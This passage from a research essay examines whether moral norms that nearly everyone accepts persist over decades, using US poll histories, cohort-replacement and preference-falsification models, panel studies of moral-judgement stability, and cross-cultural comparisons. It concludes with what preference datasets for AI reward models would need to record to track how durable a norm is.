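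A norm can last without being correct. Disapproval of interracial marriage was nearly universal in 1958 and remained the majority view for at least twenty years. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) argue in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* that what a community judges appropriate is often arbitrary, and that shared standards can stabilise bad behaviour as well as good.

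A norm may also persist because someone enforces it. Maddamsetti and Bower-Bir (2018), in *Parallels and promising directions*, point out that people who teach a norm through punishment may do so for their own benefit rather than the learner's. To distinguish a norm that depends on enforcement from one that people would keep anyway, we can ask what would happen if the penalties stopped. Something like this happened in the United States in 1967, when the Supreme Court struck down the remaining bans on interracial marriage. A year later most Americans still disapproved of such marriages, so the law alone hadn't been sustaining the norm, although families and neighbours could still punish people who broke it.

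### One survey gives the level of support but not its direction

In three hypothetical countries, 95 per cent of adults accept a norm. In the first, support is 95 per cent in every age group. In the second, it is 79 per cent among the youngest fifth of adults and 99 per cent among the rest. In the third, it is 99 per cent among the youngest fifth and 94 per cent among the rest.

Now suppose that adult life lasts 60 years, the five age groups are equal in size, nobody changes their mind, and each new generation resembles today's youngest adults. Every 12 years the oldest fifth dies and a new fifth takes its place.

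| Support | Now | After 12 years | After 24 years | After 36 years | After 48 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same at every age | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Lower among the young | 95% | 91% | 87% | 83% | 79% |
| Higher among the young | 95% | 96% | 97% | 98% | 99% |

These countries look identical in a survey that reports only the total, and a larger sample would only measure the same 95 per cent more precisely. Preference labels have the same limitation. In any of the three countries today, four randomly chosen annotators would all accept the norm 81 per cent of the time. After 48 years, that figure would be 39 per cent in the second country.

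A norm that nearly everyone accepts can have less support among the young. In a recent YouGov poll, 88 per cent of Americans approved of a married woman working when her husband could support her, but approval was 94 per cent among people aged 65 and over and 85 per cent among those under 30. If the young kept their views and later generations shared them, overall approval would gradually fall to about 85 per cent, though the gap may close as today's young people grow older.

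An age breakdown therefore hints at the direction of change, but it can mislead. *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends* (Hout, 2022) reports that only 20 per cent of American adults wanted to legalise marijuana in 1973, compared with half of those born in 1954. Anyone who projected that gap forward would have predicted a steady rise. But support fell in every generation during the 1980s, and in 1987 it stood at 17 per cent, lower than it had been fourteen years earlier. It did eventually rise, reaching 67 per cent by 2018.

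### Two near-consensuses that reversed and one that held

American polls show a sharp reversal in opinion on interracial marriage. Carroll (2007), in *Most Americans Approve of Interracial Marriages*, reports Gallup's results for the question "Do you approve or disapprove of marriage between blacks and whites?" and its earlier versions. Carroll gives the 1958 wording once as "whites and non-whites" and once as "white and colored people", but it seems unlikely that either phrase explains much of the reversal.

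| Year | Approve | Disapprove | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 4% | 94% | 3% |
| 1968 | 20% | 73% | 8% |
| 1978 | 36% | 54% | 10% |
| 1983 | 43% | 50% | 7% |
| 1991 | 48% | 42% | 10% |
| 1997 | 64% | 27% | 9% |
| 2007 | 77% | 17% | 6% |

US approval of interracial marriage had reached 94 per cent by July 2021, according to Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021). Sixty-three years earlier, there had been a near-consensus against it.

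The 1958 figure may not describe everyone. Carroll has no separate result for Black Americans that year, but 56 per cent of them approved in 1968, compared with 17 per cent of white Americans. If they had made up a tenth of the 1958 sample and approved at the 1968 rate, they alone would have contributed more than five points to total approval, which was only four per cent. Either their views changed a great deal in ten years or the poll included too few of them. The apparent consensus may have been weakest among Black Americans, who had the most at stake.

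Opinion about married women's work also reversed. In 1936 Gallup asked whether people approved of "a married woman earning money in business or industry" if she had "a husband capable of supporting her", and 18 per cent did. The polling company's own history puts disapproval at 72 per cent, but *Gallups galore*, which samples the company's published results, gives 82 per cent and a shorter wording of the question. In Gallup's 1938 poll, 78 per cent disapproved and 22 per cent approved, with little difference between men and women. By 1969, 55 per cent approved, and by 1998, 81 per cent approved and 18 per cent disapproved. The 78 per cent majority in 1938 is well below the 95 per cent suggested earlier as a test of consensus, so this case is weaker evidence about near-unanimous norms than the first.

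Disapproval of adultery, by contrast, has lasted. *Americans Consider Infidelity Wrong, but Acknowledge Its Prevalence in Society* (Gillespie, 2001) reports answers to a question about "a married person having sexual relations with someone other than their marriage partner". In 1973, 69 per cent called it always wrong and another 15 per cent almost always wrong. In 2001 the figures were 79 and 12 per cent. On a different question, whether affairs are morally acceptable or morally wrong, 89 per cent chose "morally wrong" in May 2026 (Gallup, 2026), after a dip to 85 per cent in Gallup (2023). Gallup has called the disapproval "a remarkably robust norm". Many people break it. In a 1997 poll that Gillespie cites, 64 per cent of Americans thought that at least half of married men had had an affair. People can evidently keep accepting a norm without obeying it or believing that others do.

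Attitudes to sex before marriage went the other way over the same years. In 1969, 68 per cent of Americans thought it wrong for "a man and a woman to have sexual relations before marriage". By 1973, 47 per cent said it was wrong and 43 per cent said it was not wrong, and by 2001 the figures were 38 and 60 per cent.

Americans have been divided on abortion for half a century. Since 1975 Gallup has asked whether it ought to be "legal under any circumstances, legal only under certain circumstances, or illegal in all circumstances". The answers that year were 21, 54 and 22 per cent. In May 2026 they were 33, 48 and 17 per cent. A further question splits the large middle group between people who would allow abortion in most circumstances and people who would allow it in only a few, so the group isn't a consensus. Counted that way, 48 per cent of Americans in 2026 wanted abortion legal in all or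 most cases and 49 per cent in few or none. Hout ranked 283 survey items by how much they changed, and abortion came 237th. One reason may be that generations barely disagree about it. *Does support for the legal right to an abortion differ across generations* finds minimal differences between them and larger swings between survey years, towards the conservative side in the 1980s and early 2000s and back again later.

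These cases fill all four combinations of early agreement and later change.

| | Opinion held | Opinion changed |
|---|---|---|
| Broad agreement at the start | Affairs: 84% called them always or almost always wrong in 1973, 91% in 2001 | Interracial marriage: 94% disapproved in 1958, 94% approved in 2021. Married women's work: 78% disapproved in 1938, 81% approved in 1998 |
| Division at the start | Abortion: no answer to the three-way question has moved by more than 14 points between its lowest and highest reading since 1975 | Sex before marriage: 47% called it wrong and 43% not wrong in 1973; 38% and 60% in 2001 |

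An annotator panel in 1958 would have disapproved of interracial marriage almost unanimously. A developer who treated that agreement as a sign of permanence would have locked in a view that later collapsed. A panel in 1975 would have split over abortion, and the developer would have been wrong to expect that split to give way to a settled answer.

### Does high agreement predict persistence on average?

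One objection is that these reversals are famous because they are unusual. Most moral beliefs that nearly everybody holds, such as that torturing children is wrong, have presumably not reversed in living memory, and they attract little attention. Five carefully chosen examples show that agreement doesn't guarantee durability, but not that it is poor evidence of durability.

Answering the objection requires a base rate for how often widely accepted norms last. A researcher would list every norm that, say, 90 per cent of people accepted in some past year, without looking at what happened next, and then count how many still had that support decades later.

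Hout's study covers every question that the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, asked at least four times over at least twenty years between 1972 and 2018, except questions about other people such as parents and spouses. Combining some of them left 283 items on attitudes, behaviour and identity. All 283 changed by a statistically significant amount, either between generations or within them.

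That result doesn't show that most norms changed much, because even small changes can be statistically significant in samples of up to 64,000 people. Hout also reports the correlation between people's answers and two variables together, the survey year and the respondent's year of birth. The median correlation is 0.18, which when squared means that the two variables account for about 3 per cent of the variation in answers. For approval of gay marriage, one of the biggest changes, the correlation is 0.40 and the share is 16 per cent. Most items therefore changed detectably but not by much. An international comparison, *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, likewise found that most of its survey variables changed little, especially in Mexico and South Africa.

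Neither result gives the base rate for near-unanimous norms, because a typical survey question is not one on which nearly everyone agrees. Hout standardised the items to compare them, and notes that this removes the information about levels, so that popular and unpopular opinions alike have an average of zero. Hout also mentions that answers to most of the 1970s questions on racial attitudes were already quite liberal by 1980, and that the survey dropped several of these questions for ones closer to current debates. Pollsters have little reason to keep paying for a question that everyone answers the same way, so long records are least likely to exist for the norms where we most need them.

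Gallup has repeated a list of moral issues since 2001, which provides a small sample for checking whether norms that nearly everyone accepts last. The list in Gallup (2005) covers 16 kinds of conduct. At least 80 per cent of Americans gave the same answer on four of them, and all four were still on the list in 2026.

| Called morally wrong | 2005 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Married people having an affair | 93% | 89% |
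| Polygamy | 92% | 77% |
| Cloning humans | 87% | 86% |
| Suicide | 82% | 70% |

All four kept a large majority. On three of the other 12 issues (medical testing on animals, gay or lesbian relations, and abortion), the larger side in 2005 had become the smaller side by 2026, though the gap on animal testing is now within the margin of error. So the objection is partly right, because a norm that starts with 90 per cent support is less likely to lose its majority than one that starts with 55 per cent.

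But the reason seems to be mostly that opinion on the four lopsided issues had further to move before the majority flipped. High agreement did little to stop opinion from moving, since the side that was larger in 2005 moved by an average of 8 points on those issues and about 9 on the other twelve. Part of the fall for polygamy may come from a change in the question's wording, from a husband with more than one wife to a married person with more than one spouse. Without polygamy, the average for the lopsided issues is about 6 points.

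Four norms are also far too few to show that such norms last. Even if each had a one in two chance of reversing over those 21 years, all four would survive about 6 per cent of the time. The period is short, too. In 1978, twenty years after Gallup first asked about interracial marriage, 54 per cent still disapproved, so the same test would have counted that norm as one that held.

A researcher could get a better estimate from old polls. A collection of Gallup's results up to 1971 contains more than 7,000 reports, from which the researcher could collect every question that drew a lopsided answer and ask the public a sample of them again. Until somebody does this, it is sensible to assume that near-unanimity raises the chance that a norm will last, but by an unknown amount. That is of limited use to a developer. If 90 in every 100 near-unanimous norms lasted thirty years, a developer who treated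 all 100 as fixed would be wrong about ten of them, and the labels would not show which ten.

The general direction of opinion doesn't identify which norms are at risk either, because permissive norms can lose support as well as restrictive ones. Hout found that younger generations gave more liberal answers than the oldest ones on 62 per cent of opinion items and more conservative answers on 5 per cent. But Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that acceptance of five of its 20 behaviours fell by six to nine points between 2025 and 2026. One was birth control, which 83 per cent accept, the lowest figure since Gallup first asked about it in 2012. Gallup concludes that the shift towards more permissive views has largely levelled off or reversed.

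### Generations replace one another

A consensus can disappear without anybody changing their mind, as in the second imaginary country. Sociologists call this *cohort replacement*, where a cohort is the people born in a given year or period. It seems to be the most common way for American opinion to shift. Differences between cohorts exceeded changes within them for 195 of Hout's 283 items, or 69 per cent.

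Attitudes to sex before marriage, for example, changed because the people holding the older view died. In the early 1970s, 62 per cent of Americans born before 1915 thought it always wrong, while 51 per cent of those born in 1954 thought it not wrong at all. Hout found that views within each cohort did not change significantly afterwards, and that later cohorts adopted the views of the baby boomers.

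Generational replacement alone is too slow to explain a rapid change in opinion. If adult life lasts 60 years, about 4 per cent of adults are replaced every two and a half years, so replacement can't move a national percentage by more than about 4 points in that time. Approval of interracial marriage rose 16 points, from 48 per cent in September 1994 to 64 per cent in early 1997. Sampling error and differences between the two polls could explain some of the remaining 12 points, but probably not all of them.

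Gallup's results by age point the same way over a longer period.

| Approve of interracial marriage | 1991 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 64% | 98% |
| Aged 30–49 | 56% | 97% |
| Aged 50 and over | 27% | 91% |

Everyone aged 50 or over in 2021 was at least 20 in 1991, when no more than 64 per cent of any age group approved. By 2021, 91 per cent of them approved. Deaths among the oldest and least approving can't account for that, since approval among even the youngest adults in 1991 was 27 points lower. Immigration might have contributed a little, but most of the rise must have come from adults who would have answered differently in 1991.

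The difference between these two processes matters for forecasting because replacement gives decades of warning to anyone who looks at the views of the young. There may be hardly any warning when adults of all ages change their answers together.

### People may be hiding their disagreement

Many adults can change their answers at once if they stop concealing what they already thought. The economist Timur Kuran, in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), calls this concealment *preference falsification*. People who reject a norm in private may support it in public because they expect to be punished for dissent, and their silence makes other dissenters feel more alone.

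Kuran explains sudden collapses by how people differ in the number of others who must speak out before they will. Suppose that nine people in a group of ten privately reject a norm. One of them will say so regardless. Two will speak once two others have, and the remaining six need three, four, five, six, seven and eight others respectively. The tenth person supports the norm and will never oppose it. Only the first dissenter speaks, because nobody is willing to be second, so a public vote shows 90 per cent support. Now suppose that one of the two people who needed two others becomes slightly bolder and needs only one. She speaks second, which is enough for the other to speak third, and so on until all nine have spoken. Public support falls from 90 per cent to 10, although nobody's private opinion of the norm has changed.

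Counting public statements before the collapse would not have shown how close it was. An anonymous survey would have revealed people's private opinions, but not who was waiting for whom to speak out first. Kuran argues that this is why revolutions that look inevitable afterwards surprise almost everyone at the time.

*Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) tested whether people misjudge what others think and what happens when they learn the truth. The participants were 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, where husbands have usually had the final say over whether their wives work. The men attended in groups of about 30 and answered anonymously. Eighty-seven per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. When asked to guess how many of the others in the room agreed, with a reward for accuracy, their average guess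 was 63 per cent.

The researchers then told a random half of the men the true figure for their group. Every man could choose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Of the men who had heard the figure, 32 per cent chose the service, compared with 23 per cent of the others. Three to five months later, 16 per cent of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 per cent of the other men's wives. Six per cent of the informed men's wives had been to an interview, compared with 1 per cent of the others. The difference in how many wives had such a job was small and could have been due to chance.

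In the experiment, a norm restricted women's work even though most of these men privately opposed the restriction, and it weakened when they heard one accurate number. Most men still chose the gift card, so the experiment doesn't show a full collapse, and even their mistaken guesses put support for women working above half. The men were also young city-dwellers, and the study doesn't measure how often other apparent consensuses hide so much dissent. It does suggest a simple way to check any norm a developer wants to treat as settled, which is to ask people anonymously what they think and what they believe others think, then compare the answers.

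### A committed minority can change a convention

In Kuran's account, most people already reject the norm privately. A minority can also overturn a norm that everyone else sincerely follows, if they care mainly about doing what others do.

Centola, Becker, Brackbill and Baronchelli (2018), in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, tested whether a committed minority could overturn an established norm, using ten online groups of 20 to 30 people. In each round, paired participants each proposed a name for a pictured face and earned money if the names matched. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then introduced confederates who always proposed a different one. When the confederates made up less than about a quarter of a group, they failed to change the norm. At a quarter or more, they won over most of the others. A survey would have found similar majorities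 for the original name in a group with 20 per cent dissenters and one with 25 per cent, but only the first group would have kept it.

The threshold of a quarter is specific to that game. The researchers' theory predicts different thresholds in other settings. Their participants also had no reason to prefer one name to another except that others used it. Someone who thinks hitting a dog is cruel won't start doing it because a quarter of her neighbours have. The result applies better to norms of politeness or vocabulary, which people follow largely because everyone else does.

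*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) reports a similar naming game played by language models instead of people. Each model had access only to its own recent rounds, yet the populations reached shared conventions, and committed minorities could overturn them. The size of the minority needed varied widely with the model and the existing convention. This is a reason not to assume that agreement among several interacting AI judges is stable, though choosing a name in a game is very different from judging an answer about animals.

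Outside the laboratory, tiny minorities appear to change some conventions over much longer periods. *The Dynamics of Norm Change in the Cultural Evolution of Language* (Amato, Lacasa and colleagues, 2018) followed 2,541 norms of spelling and word choice in English and Spanish books published between 1800 and 2008. One was the choice between two correct endings for the Spanish past subjunctive, *-se* and *-ra*. Writers chose *-se* about 80 per cent of the time at the start of the nineteenth century and about 20 per cent at the start of the twenty-first.

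Their model for this kind of change is simple. A share c of authors always uses the new form. The others copy what they find, so they use it as often as it already appears. If n is the current share of the new form, its share a year later is

n(next year) = (1 − c) × n + c

For the subjunctive, the best-fitting value of c is 0.005, or one author in 200. At that value, the new form takes about 94 years to rise from 20 to 50 per cent. The process has no tipping point, so a committed group of any size eventually wins, because nobody is equally committed to the old form. If a share d of authors always used the old form, the change would stop when the new form's share reached c / (c + d), or half if the two camps were the same size. Something similar may keep opinion on abortion divided, with firm camps on both sides, although people don't simply copy one another's views on abortion.

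Institutions can make conventions change much faster. When the Royal Spanish Academy ordered new spellings, such as *cuando* for *quando*, authors switched abruptly. In the model fitted to these reforms, each uncommitted author has a 20 per cent chance of following the Academy rather than copying others, and the new spelling goes from 42 to 90 per cent of uses in about nine years. American dictionaries, which had influence but no official power, had a tenth of the Academy's effect. How long a convention lasts therefore depends partly on whether any institution can change it by decree. A company whose chatbot writes a large share of what people read might come to have a similar influence on usage.

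### Facts and technology change

People who agree about a norm often rely on beliefs about how the world works. If those beliefs change, they may drop the norm without changing any deeper value. Support for a norm can also depend on circumstances. In 1977, most people accepted married women's employment, but a majority opposed it when the question specified that jobs were scarce. Hout suggests that the idea of medical marijuana may have contributed to the turn towards legalisation in the 1990s, when people who had opposed the drug as harmful began to hear that it could treat patients.

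The consensus against human cloning is especially vulnerable to change. Opposition in Gallup's polls has hardly moved in two decades, from 87 per cent in 2005 to 86 per cent in 2026, but it is less tested by experience than the norm against adultery, since most people have known of affairs and no one has met a cloned human being. Some may object because the procedure would endanger the child, and others because they think copying a person is wrong in itself. While cloning remains unsafe, both groups give the same answer, so the polls, however steady, don't measure how many people would change their answer if cloning became safe.

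Many norms about chatbots may not last, even if nearly everyone accepts them now. Nearly everyone on a panel of annotators might agree that a chatbot should refuse to tell a parent how much medicine to give a sick child. Those who object only because chatbots make mistakes could abandon the norm once chatbots make fewer mistakes than a tired doctor.

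## What measurements across time, age groups and societies add

Researchers have to measure support for a norm more than once to find out whether it is rising or falling. They can question the same people again a week or several years later, compare the young with the old, or compare one society with another. Each comparison tests the norm against a different kind of change, so a norm that looks stable in one may not in another.

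### The same people after days, weeks or months

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, studied how often people change their minds about which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including their number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add, how much they drank before diagnosis and how many violent crimes they had committed. Each session had 60 choices. Six of these came up twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new order so that participants wouldn't recognise the repeats. The results come from 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

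When participants faced the same choice again, they changed their answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the choice. They changed it least often when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and more often when the features were more evenly balanced.

Keswani and colleagues measured two kinds of stability. *Response stability* is the share of a person's answers to a repeated choice that match their most common answer. Someone who sees a choice ten times and picks Patient A eight times scores 0.8, and the lowest possible score is 0.5. *Model stability* is how consistent the rule behind a person's answers is across sessions. For each session, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to the person's 60 answers to estimate how much each feature counted. They then used the models to predict choices between 10,000 random pairs of patients and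 measured how often predictions from different sessions matched, with a correction for chance like the one in Cohen's kappa.

A participant can be stable on one measure and unstable on the other. Someone who cares equally about children and years of life will waver whenever the two balance, even if her rule never changes. Another participant may stop counting alcohol against patients halfway through the study but answer all six repeated choices as before, because none of them depends on alcohol. Still, the two measures were strongly correlated (0.65), and most people were above the median on both or below it on both. Agreement between a person's models fell slightly as the gap between sessions grew, but some disagreement is inevitable because 60 answers give only a rough estimate of anyone's rule.

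Instability made people harder to predict. The researchers trained a separate neural network on each participant's choices, using the Bradley-Terry approach common in reward models. The networks' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. When the researchers fine-tuned a single language model on everyone's choices, the difference was 5 points. For the least stable group, networks trained on one session also tended to do worse the more time had passed, and the trend was clear for three of the four sessions tested.

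A developer would want to know whether these people had changed their moral views or were just answering erratically. Careless guessing can't fully explain the changes, because people changed their answers more when they found the choice difficult, took more features into account, or took longer to decide. Many participants also relied on fewer features in later sessions. They may have been tired or have worked out which features they really cared about, and a developer couldn't tell which from their choices alone, because either would produce the same answers. The developer should presumably disregard changes caused by tiredness and respect those that reflect a considered view.

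Repeating a question a few times doesn't solve this either. Someone who picks Patient A in the first two sessions and Patient B in the last three may have made a lasting change of mind, or may be choosing at random. A person who tossed a coin each time would switch exactly once in 25 per cent of cases over five sessions, and in 50 per cent over three. Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices.

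Other studies suggest that the problem isn't limited to this one. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, questioned a smaller group about kidney patients in ten sessions, and also found that models trained on different sessions made significantly different predictions. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (2020) found that judgements about dilemmas in which one person must be sacrificed to save others were about as stable as answers to two general questionnaires about morality. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is key*, argue that dataset creators should routinely measure how often annotators agree with themselves. In their experiments on four language tasks, annotators gave inconsistent answers about a quarter of the time.

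Studies that repeat a question after two weeks are far too short to test whether a norm will last for decades, but they do provide a baseline for error. If people contradict themselves 10 per cent of the time within a fortnight, a study in which 10 per cent of them answer differently after ten years is no evidence that anyone's views have changed. Kidney allocation is also a deliberately hard problem on which thoughtful people waver, and most people would probably give much more consistent answers about whether it is wrong to hit a dog.

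Opinions that people see as moral may last longer than others. Luttrell and Togans (2020) tested this in five studies covering 19 topics, from coffee and football to gun control and same-sex marriage. The 1,395 participants gave their attitudes twice, between two days and two months apart, and rated how far each attitude rested on their moral beliefs. The coefficient linking first and second answers was 0.85 for strongly moralised attitudes and 0.73 for weakly moralised ones (one standard deviation above and below the average). Two people whose first ratings differed by 40 points on a 100-point scale would therefore be expected to differ by about 34 points the second time if their attitudes were strongly moralised, and by about 29 if they were weakly moralised.

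This effect is real but small, accounting for about 2 per cent of the variance in later attitudes. It also varied between topics and was reversed for a few, such as coffee and recycling. In a one-year follow-up of 149 people, attitudes to alcohol showed the same pattern somewhat more weakly. A developer could reasonably ask people whether they hold a norm for moral reasons, but shouldn't expect the answer to predict much about attitudes over the next thirty years. Many of the Americans who disapproved of interracial marriage in 1958 would surely have called their view a moral conviction.

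### The same people over years

Longer studies can show whether adults change their opinions permanently. Between 2006 and 2014, the General Social Survey interviewed three groups of American adults three times each, at intervals of about two years. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) used these interviews to compare two accounts of how people answer the same question over several years.

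In the *settled dispositions* account, each adult has a fixed baseline. A news story or a bad mood may push an answer away from it, but the effect doesn't carry over to the next interview. In the *active updating* account, whatever changes someone's answer also changes the starting point for the next one. The two accounts make different predictions about the third interview:

predicted third answer = constant + β × (φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer)

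Here β measures how predictable people are, and φ (phi) is the relative weight of the more recent answer. If opinions are settled, the first two answers indicate the baseline equally well, so φ is 0.5. If people update their opinions, the second answer is the better indicator and φ rises towards 1.

One question was whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of them had only temporarily departed from a stable opinion, about half, or 129, would have repeated their second answer in the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey treat the 18 extra people, less than 1 per cent of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change.

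That is probably an underestimate, because people who have really changed their minds will nearly always repeat their new answer, and the expected 129 includes only half of them. If 37 people had changed for good and the other 220 had split evenly, 147 would have repeated their second answer. Those 37 people are 1.6 per cent of the sample, which is about twice Kiley and Vaisey's figure but still very few.

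Kiley and Vaisey examined 183 attitudes and behaviours in this way. About 40 per cent showed no sign of updating. By their method of counting, fewer than 1 per cent of people made lasting changes on most items, and no more than 5 per cent did on any item. In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) analysed the same items separately for each group of interviewees, which gave 536 cases. The settled account fitted better in 71 per cent of cases and the updating account in 16 per cent, and the rest were inconclusive.

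Four years may be too short to catch changes that come with marriage, children or a new job. Lersch's *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) used studies from five countries that followed people for 3 to 36 years, and found lasting change on most questions. But the changes were small. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, by Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, reports that Lersch's results imply an average change of only 0.07 standard deviations in ten years.

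Edelmann and colleagues suggest that researchers ask how much adults change rather than whether they do. They studied 609 items from seven surveys in Australia, Germany, Britain, Switzerland and the United States. For each item, they separated lasting differences between people from lasting change within people, and set aside short-term fluctuation and error. Lasting change within people made up a median of 9.4 per cent of the total variation, and never more than 26 per cent. It was especially low for gender roles, civil liberties and religious identity, and highest for items such as confidence in particular leaders and satisfaction with life, which are less like moral norms.

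These results suggest that a norm is durable in one respect, since most adults who accept it now will go on accepting it. But even slow change adds up if it goes in one direction. If 1 per cent of all adults abandoned a norm every two years and nobody took it up, support would fall from 97 to 82 per cent in thirty years.

Kiley and Vaisey's method could also miss the kind of general shift that overturns a consensus. If everyone moves the same distance in the same direction, the constant in the equation absorbs the movement and φ doesn't reflect it.

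Settled opinions can also become unsettled. Answers to all six questions about gay rights showed updating, while leading American politicians were changing their positions and the issue was constantly in the news. Support for legalising marijuana was also rising then, but Kiley and Vaisey found little updating on it and attribute the rise mainly to cohort replacement. A study that ended in 2000 might have classed both opinions as settled. Vaisey and Kiley say their results don't rule out lasting change if circumstances change.

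Participants in these studies were at least 18, and many seem to have formed their views before the first interview. On some questions, including whether most people can be trusted, all the evidence of people updating their views came from those aged 30 or under. If adults rarely change their views, a norm's future depends heavily on what the next generation learns while young, which a study of today's adults does not measure.

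### Why an age gap is hard to interpret

Comparing today's young adults with their elders is the obvious substitute for waiting to see whether a norm lasts. In the YouGov poll on married women's work, approval was nine points lower among people under 30 than among those aged 65 and over. A gap like this could reflect age, period or cohort effects, which Vaisey (2023) defines in *How common is opinion change*.

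An *age effect* comes from growing older. People might become more accepting of working wives once they have a household to support, in which case today's young will catch up. A *cohort effect* comes from experiences that a generation shared early in life. If the gap is a cohort effect, today's young will keep their lower approval as they age. A *period effect* comes from events that influence everyone alive at the time. It can produce an age gap in a single survey only if the events affect some ages more than others, as an online campaign might if it reached mainly the young.

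A second survey helps, but it can't fully separate the effects of age, birth year and survey year, because a person's birth year is always the survey year minus their age. Any two of these numbers determine the third, so there are only two independent facts from which to estimate three effects. The invented figures below show the percentage of people who accept a norm in two surveys, followed by two forecasts.

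| | Aged 20 | Aged 40 | Aged 60 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 survey | 85 | 90 | 95 | 90 |
| 2026 survey | 80 | 85 | 90 | 85 |
| 2046, if generations differ | 80 | 80 | 85 | 82 |
| 2046, if ageing and events explain the figures | 80 | 85 | 90 | 85 |

One explanation is that each generation accepts the norm less than the one before, and nobody changes their mind. Another is that acceptance rises by five points with every twenty years of age, while events between 2006 and 2026 lowered it by five points for everyone. Both explanations fit all six survey figures exactly.

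These explanations lead to different forecasts. Suppose nothing new happens after 2026. If differences between generations explain the figures, and the 20-year-olds of 2046 resemble those of 2026, average acceptance falls to about 82 per cent and later to 80. If ageing and events explain them, it stays at 85.

Following the same people wouldn't settle the question. Among those who were 20 in 2006, 85 per cent accepted the norm then and 85 per cent accepted it at 40. Their views may not have changed, or the effects of ageing and events may have cancelled each other out.

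Researchers have to add assumptions to separate the effects of age, period and cohort. Vaisey presents a common method that estimates a curve for age and treats the differences between periods and between cohorts as random variation around zero. The resulting estimates of how much each matters depend on that assumption as well as on the data. Abrupt changes are easier to interpret than steady trends, since ageing and the replacement of generations are too gradual to cause abrupt changes.

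A developer who finds an age gap should therefore treat it as a warning and make more than one forecast, including one in which young people never come to support the norm as they age. If the norm keeps its support even in that forecast, the uncertainty about whether they will doesn't matter much. If it survives only in forecasts where they do, the developer has no good grounds for calling it durable.

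### Agreement across societies

Comparing societies tests whether a norm depends on local conditions. A norm that people accept under different laws, religions and levels of wealth seems more likely to last if one of these changes.

The broadest evidence of moral agreement across societies comes from *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), in which Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse searched ethnographers' descriptions of 60 societies for moral judgements about seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing resources fairly and respecting other people's property. Of the 962 judgements they found, 961 treated the behaviour as good.

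That agreement is impressive, but it concerns very general norms. Almost everyone can approve of helping relatives and still disagree about whether a married woman helps her family by taking a job. American opinion on that question reversed, though Americans presumably still approved of helping family. A reward model scores particular answers to particular requests, so it needs the specific norm as well as the general one. Ethnographers also describe what a community approves of, usually without counting dissenters, and their descriptions don't show whether approval was rising or falling.

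Countries that agree on a norm can all change their views together. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, surveyed more than 25,000 people in 90 societies about 150 norms of everyday behaviour. Where they could compare the answers with data from about twenty years earlier, they found a general shift towards more permissive norms, although people had become less tolerant of the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour. These norms are often closer to manners than to morals, but a developer who found that two countries agreed on one of them twenty years ago could have seen both abandon it since.

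One reason for common movement is that societies aren't independent of one another. Some share a norm because they descend from the same earlier society or adopted the same religion. Others share it because their members watch the same films and use the same websites. In either case, the agreement of ten societies may reflect a single origin. If r is the correlation between any two societies' positions on a norm, the number of independent observations that n societies are worth is roughly

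n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the correlation between societies is only 0.1, 60 societies provide about as much evidence as 9 independent ones. If it is 0.5, they provide about as much as 2. The societies in Curry and colleagues' sample come from different cultural regions, which reduces the effect of shared ancestry but can't remove it. Surveys conducted now are more exposed to the effect of shared media.

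A norm's history can help separate these cases. If societies accepted it before they had much contact, and kept it through different kinds of government and economy, their agreement is good evidence that the norm doesn't depend on a particular kind of either. Societies that converged on a norm in the past twenty years may have copied it from a common source and could drop it just as quickly. Even norms that societies reached independently can change. Many societies that had little or no contact with one another accepted slavery, and almost every society now condemns it.

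### What a preference dataset would need to record

Developers already pay people to make thousands of moral judgements, so they could collect much of this evidence themselves. Four kinds of information would make a preference dataset useful for studying the durability of norms.

| Information | What it would allow researchers to test |
|---|---|
| Date of each label | Whether support for a norm is rising or falling |
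| Annotator's year of birth | Whether generations differ, and whether the gap persists |
| Items repeated word for word | Whether opinions changed, rather than the questions |
| Returning annotators, with a lasting identifier | Whether individuals changed, or different people answered |

The General Social Survey has all four, though it follows the same individuals only in its panels. No major preference dataset appears to have been designed to provide all four. DICES and DIVE, the datasets of unsafe conversations and images, link each label to an individual annotator and that person's age group, but the researchers designed them to compare people at one time. In PluriHarms, the same 100 people judged every request, but there was no later round either. Ghafouri and colleagues had to test those people's consistency on similar rather than identical requests. Keswani and colleagues' public kidney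 data contain exact repeats and returning participants but span only two weeks. The oldest of these datasets, DICES, dates from 2023, so none of them could yet contain more than about three years of change.

If annotators in 2036 judged a pair of answers from MultiPref, they might prefer one because the other sounded like an old chatbot. Items repeated over time should therefore include plain questions about the norm, such as whether it is acceptable to hit a dog during training, as well as chatbot answers. Annotators also need the same instructions each time.

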